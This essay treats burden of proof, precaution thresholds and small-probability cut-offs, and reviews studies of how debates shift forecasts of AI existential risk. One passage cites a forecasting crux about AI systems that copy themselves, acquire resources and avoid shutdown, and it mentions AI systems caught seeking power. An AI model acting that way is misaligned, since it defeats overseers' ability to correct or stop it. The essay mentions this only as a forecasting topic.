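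Criminal courts set a high standard of proof because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and let p be the probability of guilt. The expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so the court should convict only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

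*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) warns that this 91 percent threshold for conviction need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. If a court tries 100 people who each have a 95 percent chance of being guilty, it will convict them all, with about five wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. The threshold is based on how bad each kind of mistake is, and it doesn't predict how often the court will make them.

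### The burden in a discussion

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that writers on argumentation had borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. A court needs a threshold because it has to act, but people discussing a risk often aim only to make someone more or less confident, which doesn't require one. When the critic's objection lowered the panel's credence in the third step from 0.1 to 0.028, nobody had to say whether either figure counted as proof.

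*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends a role for the burden outside court. In its continuation of Wigmore's example, A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise. B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A answers that many other experts agree. B only has to raise doubts about A's evidence, not show that values will fall, and A has to answer those doubts if he wants M's money. Without some agreement about what each side has to show, a discussion like this could go on indefinitely.

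These views are compatible if we treat "whoever asserts must support" as a rule about who should speak next. We can reasonably ask the panel why it chose 0.1. A poor answer would undercut that figure, but it wouldn't show that the right figure is zero.

The rule also applies to the objector. A critic who says only that the panel hasn't justified its figure has to explain what is wrong with the justification. If she says that the probability is below one in a billion, she has made a strong claim and has to support it. She can easily go from the first claim to the second without noticing. The scholar Richard Gaskins thought public debate was full of a similar mistake, which he summed up as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

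### The burden in a decision

A laboratory director can't suspend judgment as a reader can, because she has to decide whether to run the experiment. How small a probability of catastrophe must be for her to ignore it depends on the harm from running a dangerous experiment and the loss from cancelling a safe one.

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the director pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution is worth taking if

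C + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to C < rpL. The probability at which it becomes worthwhile is therefore

p* = C/(rL).

Suppose the precaution does as much harm as 1,000 deaths, perhaps because it delays a useful treatment, and it would halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people. Then p* is 1,000 divided by four billion, or 2.5 in 10 million.

| Panel's estimate | Probability | Multiple of the threshold |
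|---|---|---|
| Before the critic's objection | 0.0011 | 4,400 |
| At 80 percent confidence in the objection | 0.00038 | 1,520 |
| If the four steps were impossible | 0.0001 | 400 |

The critic's objection is sound and removes about two-thirds of the estimated risk, but the director should take the precaution with or without it. The objection would change that decision if the precaution meant losing between about 1.5 million and 4.4 million lives, because the threshold for acting would then lie between the old risk estimate and the new one.

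An objection to the precaution may weaken the case for taking it more than an objection to the danger would. If the precaution removed only a millionth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 12.5 percent, far above the panel's original estimate. The precaution might also work against only one route to catastrophe. A thicker wall, for example, would make it harder for the material to escape but do nothing about other kinds of catastrophe. If the critic showed that the four steps were impossible, the wall would save nobody, although a 1 in 10,000 risk would remain.

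With the original costs, a director who refuses the precaution because nobody has proved the danger is acting as if its probability were below 2.5 in 10 million. That takes a great deal of confidence, since even a good safety argument may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, as Ord and colleagues pointed out. Lack of proof alone therefore doesn't justify refusing, but she could still dispute the values of C, r and L, or deny that expected loss should decide the matter.

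### What precautionary principles add

A *precautionary principle* is a rule for acting on a danger before science has settled whether it is real. A weak version says that scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone a worthwhile precaution. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, applies such a principle to serious or irreversible environmental damage and limits it to cost-effective measures. The formula already implies something similar, since the probability needed to justify a cheap precaution against a huge loss is far below certainty. The weak principle is still useful against people who treat every unproven danger as having zero probability.

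Under a strong version of the principle, nobody may carry out a potentially catastrophic activity until they have shown that it is safe. This gives the laboratory the burden of persuasion. It also disregards C, because the experiment has to stop however many lives it would save. If "shown that it is safe" means proof beyond any doubt, no laboratory could ever meet the standard. If it means that the risk is below some level, the principle has to specify that level, and it is sensible to base it on how much harm each kind of error would do.

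Critics of the strong version object that precautions carry risks too. Cancelling the experiment might send the researchers to a more careless laboratory, and then the same principle would seem to forbid cancelling it. Let q be the probability that the precaution itself causes a catastrophe of the same size. Ignoring the very small chance that both catastrophes would happen, the threshold becomes

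p* = (C/L + q)/r.

If q is 1 in 100,000, the threshold rises to about 0.00002, and the panel should still take the precaution. If q is 1 in 5,000, the threshold rises to about 0.0004. The original estimate of 0.0011 is above this and the revised estimate of 0.00038 is just below it, so the critic's objection would change the panel's decision.

A defender of the strong principle could answer that a pause can end if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to prefer a temporary precaution while researchers gather evidence, but not a good reason to ignore q, because a catastrophe caused by a precaution is just as permanent.

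### How far a one percent chance goes

People who disagree about future generations have argued about the burden of proof without using many of these terms. They disagree about the time of perils hypothesis, which says that today's high existential risk will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* explains why this hypothesis matters so much.

Suppose every century is worth the same amount, v, and humanity has the same chance r of going extinct in each one. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century, that is only four centuries' worth. If humanity survives this century, the expected value is v/r, or five centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18, raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which is worth a tenth of a century.

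The calculation gives the same answer for any r. Cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth is also worth a tenth of a century, because in a safer world the smaller reduction protects a longer future. Thorstad shows that assuming later centuries will be better doesn't help much. Even if each century's value grows with the square of its number, cutting the 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the present century.

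The time of perils hypothesis changes this. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and one in a million in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth about a million centuries, and the same 2 percent is worth 20,000 centuries. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is not well supported, and that people who think the present danger is high therefore have trouble showing that reducing it has astronomical value.

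In his 2025 post "Rule high stakes in, not out", Chappell objected that this reasoning sets the sceptic's burden of proof too low. Someone who is 99 percent confident in the constant-risk model and gives the time of perils a 1 percent probability should value the precaution at about 200 centuries, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1 percent. Showing that the hypothesis is probably false, or that the arguments for it are inconclusive, therefore makes little difference. Chappell wrote that a sceptic has to show that the high-stakes scenario is vanishingly unlikely, unless an opposite scenario cancels it.

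Thorstad replied that December in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He calls the move the *nontrivial probability gambit*. Someone making it responds to doubts about a strong claim by giving the claim a probability like 1 percent, without offering substantial new evidence for it. The strong versions of the hypothesis combine claims about how high the risk is now, how soon and how far it will fall, and how long it will stay low. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability of 1 percent, or even one in a quadrillion, and thinks the people who rely on it have to supply the argument.

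He also thinks the move weakens the argument each time someone repeats it. A blogger he quotes, Bentham's Bulldog, starts from an estimate of 10⁵² future people, gives it a 0.01 percent chance of being right, and still finds that reducing extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10²⁸ lives. But this kind of argument also depends on assumptions about how to handle tiny probabilities and how much we owe to people in the far future. If eight independent assumptions each have a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is one in 10 quadrillion. This objection is weaker if the assumptions tend to be true together, or if some of them are alternative ways to reach the same conclusion.

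Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his numbers were illustrations for readers with priors similar to his, and his point was about how expected value works. He added that Thorstad's published paper had called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive, which is different from arguing that its probability is negligible. In his view, Thorstad had picked the most likely model and calculated the expected value from that model alone.

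Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and "probably false" is too weak to establish what Thorstad wanted to show. But Thorstad's later argument is about whether the probability is negligible, and Chappell's arithmetic doesn't settle that. In the example, the time of perils contributes as much as the constant-risk model when its probability is 0.1/20,000, or 1 in 200,000. Readers should side with Chappell about the example if they think the probability is much higher than that, and with Thorstad if they think it is much lower.

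Each man tries to put the burden of proof on the other, but neither default helps a reader who has to choose a credence. Treating the hypothesis as credible until someone refutes it and treating it as negligible until someone supports it are both claims about its probability. It would be more useful to argue about the separate parts of the hypothesis, such as how often societies that learn to control a danger keep it under control.

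The dispute also matters less for some decisions. The director's threshold of 2.5 in 10 million is based only on the eight billion people alive now, so she doesn't need a view about the next million years.

### Extraordinary claims

An earlier post in Thorstad's series criticises people who make extraordinary claims on less than extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and it is correct about credences. If a claim has a prior probability of one in a billion, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about a billion to bring it to even odds.

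But a precaution may be worth taking long before anyone believes the claim. Raising the probability from one in a billion to the director's threshold of 2.5 in 10 million takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 250. She could then be right to take the precaution while still being almost certain that no catastrophe will happen. So an objector may be right that there isn't enough evidence to believe the claim without having given any reason against the precaution.

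People can also disagree about which claim is extraordinary. One person compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and thinks the warnings are extraordinary. Another considers machines that would outperform people at nearly everything, and thinks it extraordinary to be 99.9999 percent confident that they will stay under control. Andreessen assumes the first comparison when he demands extraordinary proof. He would need to defend it, because most of the disagreement is about which comparison to use.

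### Proposed cut-offs

Some critics try to avoid these disputes by calling a risk argument a Pascal's mugging, on the grounds that some probabilities are too small to count, whatever the stakes. This objection often fails against claims about the danger itself, since Carlsmith's estimate for AI was about 5 percent and later more than 10. It is stronger against a claim that one person's donation could save the world. In a passage that *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest that carefully spending a billion dollars would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If the chance is proportional to the money, a thousand dollars has a 1 in 100 billion chance.

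The idea of a cut-off is older than the mugger. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli first proposed in a more complicated form in 1713, somebody flips a coin until it lands heads. In the modern version, described in *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the player wins $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each outcome adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are infinite because there is no limit to the number of flips. Yet half of all players would win only $2, and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

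One solution is to ignore the very long runs of tails. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, traces this to the idea of *moral certainty*, a probability so close to 1 that people may treat it as 1. Nicolaus's uncle James Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set the threshold by law, mentioning 99/100 and 999/1000 as possibilities. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes treating very small probabilities as zero regardless of the stakes. Thorstad reports that the Marquis de Condorcet put the cut-off at around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at 1 in a million, and Monton at 1 in 2 quadrillion.

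| Cut-off | Probability ignored below | Expected winnings in the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|
| James Bernoulli's stricter suggestion | 1 in 1,000 | $9 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 100,000 | $16 |
| Borel | 1 in 1,000,000 | $19 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

All of these cut-offs give the game a sensible price, but the highest is two trillion times the lowest, so the choice between them affects which dangers to ignore. The critic's objection would be decisive only with James Bernoulli's cut-off of 1 in 1,000, because it lowers the panel's estimate from just above that figure to below it. Even Monton's cut-off lets Pascal refuse the mugger, whose story he gave a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. But Pascal's descendant in the pub gave the stranger's story one chance in a quadrillion, which is above Monton's cut-off, and would still have to buy the pint.

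How people behave doesn't show where the cut-off should be. Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for shortened versions of the St. Petersburg game and concluded that they ignored outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. That cut-off would be much too high for running a nuclear power station, and he suggests that neglecting small probabilities may have made great disasters more likely.

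### One large risk or many small ones

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off can depend on how the risk is described. A 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per century is well above Condorcet's and Borel's limits. But a century has about 53 million minutes, so the chance in any one minute is about 1 in 5 billion, which is below both. Someone who ignores the danger in every minute ignores it for the whole century. Hiller and Hasan's mugger uses the same trick when he tells Pascal to disregard the chance of a blow in each quadrillionth of a second.

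Groups cause a similar problem. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* points out that, under a cut-off, it could be wrong for one person to take on a project but right for a group of 100, because the group's chance of success is about 100 times higher. The post compares work on existential risk with political campaigning, where it estimates that a volunteer has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of swinging an American presidential election. Nobody tells volunteers to stay at home because that chance is too low.

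Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which every outcome falls below the cut-off. Somebody picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, say, two million, and the player receives that many dollars. Each outcome then has a probability of just under 1 in 2 million, and the average prize is about a million dollars. Anyone would want to play, but a person who ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million would ignore all the outcomes of this game.

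The obvious fix is to group outcomes before applying the cut-off. *Tail discounting* ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, so it keeps nearly all of the prizes in Pruss's game. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads to verdicts much like the ones it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Changing the cut-off to suit the context doesn't avoid this dilemma.

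Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also notes that excluding a possibility affects every choice it bears on. If the director treats the chance of a laboratory catastrophe as zero, she will refuse to pay a penny for a bet that pays a billion dollars if one happens, and she would sell that same bet to someone else for a penny.

It is hard to avoid these problems without accepting others. Suppose a person is certain to get a prize, and somebody repeatedly offers to make it ten times better in exchange for one percent of her remaining chance of getting it. Each trade looks good, but after 1,375 of them her chance of getting anything is about one in a million. If she keeps trading, she ends up like Pascal in the alley, having given up a good thing for a tiny chance of an enormous one. If she stops, she refuses a prize ten times better to avoid a very slight increase in the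 risk of getting nothing. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory that keeps trading reckless and one that stops timid, and they show that both have serious problems. The only way to avoid both is to say that each trade is an improvement but that all of them together are not.

The objection "this is Pascal's mugging" points to a real difficulty in expected-value reasoning, but it doesn't provide a solution that everyone can accept. Anyone who raises it should at least state the probability below which she would ignore a risk, say which description of the risk she applies that cut-off to, and check whether she would accept the same rule for insurance or air safety.

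### One in a million

People routinely take precautions against dangers with probabilities around one in a million, and nobody accuses them of falling for Pascal's mugging. In the passage Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill give the examples of wearing a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride and a seat belt for a 500-mile drive. Each trip carries roughly a one in a million risk of death. The aviation industry goes further by designing airliners to land safely on the remaining engine if one fails, and by having pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience.

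This is a good reply to an objector who thinks one in a million is automatically too small to matter, but it doesn't show that people should act on a probability of one in a quadrillion. The precautions in these examples, such as wearing a seat belt, also take little money or effort. An objector could accept all the examples and still reject a precaution against catastrophe because it costs too much for the risk it removes. That would be an ordinary disagreement about C and r, and it wouldn't require a special rule about small probabilities.

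Another difference is that we know fairly well how often bicycles crash and engines fail. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* uses a similar point to defend cut-offs. Our evidence is often too coarse to support a tiny probability, and rounding it down to zero may then be reasonable. On this view, the size of a probability matters less than how well evidence supports it. If astronomers calculated a one in a billion chance of an asteroid impact from years of observations, people could reasonably act on it, whereas Pascal made up his 1 in 10 quadrillion on the spot.

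The argument is most convincing when the evidence gives no reason to favour a danger over its opposite, as in the mugger's case. It is less convincing when we know how the catastrophe could happen but can't tell from the evidence whether its probability is one in a million or one in a billion. The director's threshold lies between those figures, so rounding down would settle her decision in favour of the experiment without evidence that the lower figure is right.

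### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts should stop trying to express this kind of ignorance as a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. In his terms, our *Belief* that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because we know of one star. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one. If we had to give a single probability, we might say 1/3, since one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

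He writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.25, which could stand for very different judgments:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
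|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Both experts have three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it, so both say 0.25. A policymaker who hears only that number can't tell that one of them has a settled view and the other knows almost nothing. Lohn therefore recommends also asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

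His questions help with many disputes about the burden of proof. Someone who says "there is no evidence that AI will kill us" is claiming that Belief is low, and someone who answers "you can't rule it out" is claiming that Plausibility is high. Both claims can be true of AI, as they can of the die, so neither refutes the other.

The director still has to decide whether to take the precaution. Suppose the panel reports a Belief in a catastrophe of 1 in 10 million and a Plausibility of 1 in 100. Her threshold of 2.5 in 10 million lies between them. If she acts on Belief, she runs the experiment without the precaution until somebody proves the danger. Acting on Plausibility means taking the precaution until somebody proves the experiment safe. For anything in between, she has to choose how much of the panel's ignorance to count as danger, which gives her a single number again.

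## Whether argument changes minds: evidence from disputes about AI risk

If the panel and its critic disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, they would naturally talk it over. Researchers have recorded people's credences before and after such discussions about AI risk. People who already knew the subject mostly changed their credences very little.

### The 2022 tournament

The first large attempt was a forecasting contest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 estimating the probabilities of various catastrophes. The institute wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

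In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments and had too little time to absorb them, since they had only a couple of months and a dozen other questions to consider.

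### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and his co-authors published the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

All eleven sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. To recruit them, the organisers first asked for names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

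The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. The sceptics also read essays making the case for AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

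They were forecasting existential catastrophe under a narrower definition than Carlsmith's. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. If AI systems took permanent control but left billions of people alive, Carlsmith would probably call that an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet this study's definition.

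| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell. This makes the concerned group look much more flexible than it was, because in terms of odds its median fell by a quarter and the sceptics' median rose by a fifth.

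Argument accounts for little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had responded to AI, which they would have seen in the news anyway, since GPT-4 had just come out. A fourth had thought more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose. A fifth had come to think an AI takeover was more likely relative to a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

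Alexander's explanation doesn't fit these people, because they had plenty of time and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The result isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

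### How the study scored a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the answer was yes.

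The *value of information* of a question measures how much a person expects its answer to change her own credence. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 3 percent. She thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If it happened, her estimate of the catastrophe risk would stay at 3 percent, so the question has no value of information for her.

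Rosenberg and colleagues also give examples of a good crux. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks a question has a 20 percent chance of resolving yes. Her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent if it does and rise to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. The weighted average is 25 percent, as Yudkowsky's equation requires. A sceptic at 1 percent might have a different crux, also with a 20 percent chance of a yes, which would raise his estimate to 3.37 percent if the answer is yes and lower it to 0.41 percent if it is no. Questions like these are roughly 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. At least half of each group had a crux this good or better.

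The score depends partly on how likely each answer is, so an event that would completely change someone's mind can still score low if she is almost certain it won't happen. The study calls such events red flags, and a search for high-scoring cruxes will miss them.

A second score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much the answer to a question should change the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should narrow the gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

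### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

If two people disagree about a claim but agree on how likely each answer to a related question is, they can't expect learning the answer to bring them closer together on average. By conservation of expected evidence, each person's average future credence in the claim must equal her present one. Since both average over the same probabilities, the average gap between them can't be smaller than the present gap.

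Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and a concerned researcher who puts it at 25 percent are waiting for METR's finding. In the first case, both think there is a 20 percent chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities. In the second, the sceptic still thinks the chance is 20 percent, but the researcher thinks it is 60 percent. All the numbers are hypothetical.

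| | Both say 20% | Sceptic says 20%, researcher says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Credences if METR finds the abilities | 3% and 33% | 3% and 33% |
| Credences if it doesn't | 0.5% and 23% | 0.5% and 13% |
| Gap if it finds them | 30 points | 30 points |
| Gap if it doesn't | 22.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Average gap | 24 points | 19.5 points |

The last figure in the second case is based on a 40 percent chance, halfway between the two forecasts. The average gap stays the same in the first case but shrinks in the second, because one forecaster will soon learn that her forecast was poor.

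A good convergent crux therefore needs a disagreement about the near future, and there was little of that. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests a more general reason, which is that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them together, since otherwise they would already disagree less. That seems too quick, because the pair in the second case disagree a lot and do have a useful question, whose answer they haven't seen yet.

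The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best ones were mostly about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. A research project could therefore settle one group's main doubt without changing the other group's view. Some of the most familiar topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were poor cruxes for both groups.

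One question that did well for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something surprising had happened. That inference is reasonable, but a group whose members all watch one another might be slow to react to anything.

### Where the two groups agree

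The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

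Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1 percent and 32 percent. The two sides were closer on this question, which allowed for survivors, than on extinction, but the gap was still wide.

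Several sceptics found even their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. The arithmetic supports this for cheap precautions. A 0.12 percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 9.6 million lives, so someone who accepts every objection the sceptics made could still have good reason to pay for safety work.

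### Trust in long arguments

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future. Karnofsky's cluster thinkers would also distrust such arguments.

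Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One wondered whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only when they are about AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. A third accepted that but replied that it doesn't help, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that an argument that fails to persuade smart people chosen for their record of good predictions probably isn't strong enough to outweigh the poor history of such arguments.

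The last point is strong, but it isn't clear which side has the longer argument. The concerned group began the summary of its own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this out of their summary of that position. If survival requires a working safety method, careful companies and alert governments, the reassuring argument also has several steps, and a person who distrusts long arguments first has to decide what happens by default.

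People may also not build their conclusions out of steps. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) compared persuasive essays about AI risk that concentrated on different parts of the case. It found little evidence that any essay was better than the others at persuading readers of a particular step. Alexander thought that readers who became more worried in general might have raised their probabilities at every step, though the data were too noisy to be sure. If he was right, a reader's credence in a single step may partly reflect how she feels about the conclusion, which is a reason to be careful with estimates like Carlsmith's that multiply the probabilities of the steps.

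### What the study can show about motives

Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible explanation for the lack of movement, but they can't distinguish it from honest disagreement with their design. The organisers chose the groups for their opposite views, so the groups differed in both motive and prior belief, and the study had nothing like Thaler's messages to separate the two. It also had no group that made the same forecasts without the discussions.

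In terms of odds, the two groups' medians moved by similar amounts. One reader of the institute's summary argued that the groups had unequal motives, because the safety researchers are some of the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 or 3 percent. That may be true, but it would lead us to expect the concerned group to have moved less.

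The study does rule out, at least for these 22 people, the explanation that they disagreed because they hadn't listened. It may also allow a better test of motives later, because participants wrote down in 2023 how much certain answers would change their credence. If METR announces a finding that a sceptic predicted would triple his credence, and his credence doesn't change, he will owe people an explanation. He might have a good one, since he will have learned other things in the meantime.

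### People who stop reading

Defenders of a risk argument often ask whether its critics have engaged with it. In *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why this question can be misleading. People who find an early step implausible usually stop there, so those who know the whole argument are mostly people who found each step convincing enough to continue.

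Suppose 1,000 people start reading an argument with five steps. At each step, 70 percent of those still reading accept it, and the rest stop reading. About 240 people reach the fifth step and 168 accept it. A survey of everyone who read the whole argument would find 70 percent support, although only 17 percent of the people who started were persuaded. The argument could be bad and still produce these figures. So if most specialists in AI risk think the risk is high, part of the reason may be that people who thought otherwise went to work on something else.

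Someone who stopped reading an argument at its first step may have had an excellent reason, since the argument fails if that step is false. But she may also have stopped because of a misunderstanding that the second page would have cleared up. Her opinion is worth more if she can explain why she stopped.

The 2023 study partly avoids this problem, because its sceptics kept going for a median of 80 hours when many of them would otherwise have stopped. They remained unconvinced, which suggests that the two sides differ in more than how much they have read. But the study has its own selection problem. Its sceptics had to have a forecast below 1 percent in the tournament, which excluded any superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to go higher.

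### An evening at Harvard

A shorter encounter had a bigger effect on people who were new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, followed by 13 minutes for the audience.

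About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

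| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved the most because the others had already heard the argument. But then those who knew the subject well should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and all the groups started from similar estimates. The newcomers who came may already have been unusually worried, the effect of hearing the argument may wear off, or people who read further may find counterarguments that cancel it. Surveying the same audience a year later would help separate these explanations.

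Newcomers also gained the most confidence, rising by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares say that people who changed their estimates tended to gain confidence, and take this as further evidence that they were updating their beliefs, but a skilled salesman could produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favouring the hypothesis that people tended to raise their estimates over the hypothesis that increases and decreases were equally likely. This is strong evidence that people tended to raise their estimates, but it doesn't show whether they had good reason to.

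The speaker co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they should give higher numbers afterward, although the survey was anonymous. Their median estimate before the talk was around 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

### Where podcast guests part ways

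Even if argument rarely brings the sides together, it is still useful to know what they disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic argument, and classified 82 percent of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions. Many pairs combined arguments by people who had never met. The models then searched for the premises on which the two arguments conflicted. A *root* disagreement would remain even if the two sides settled all their others.

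| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
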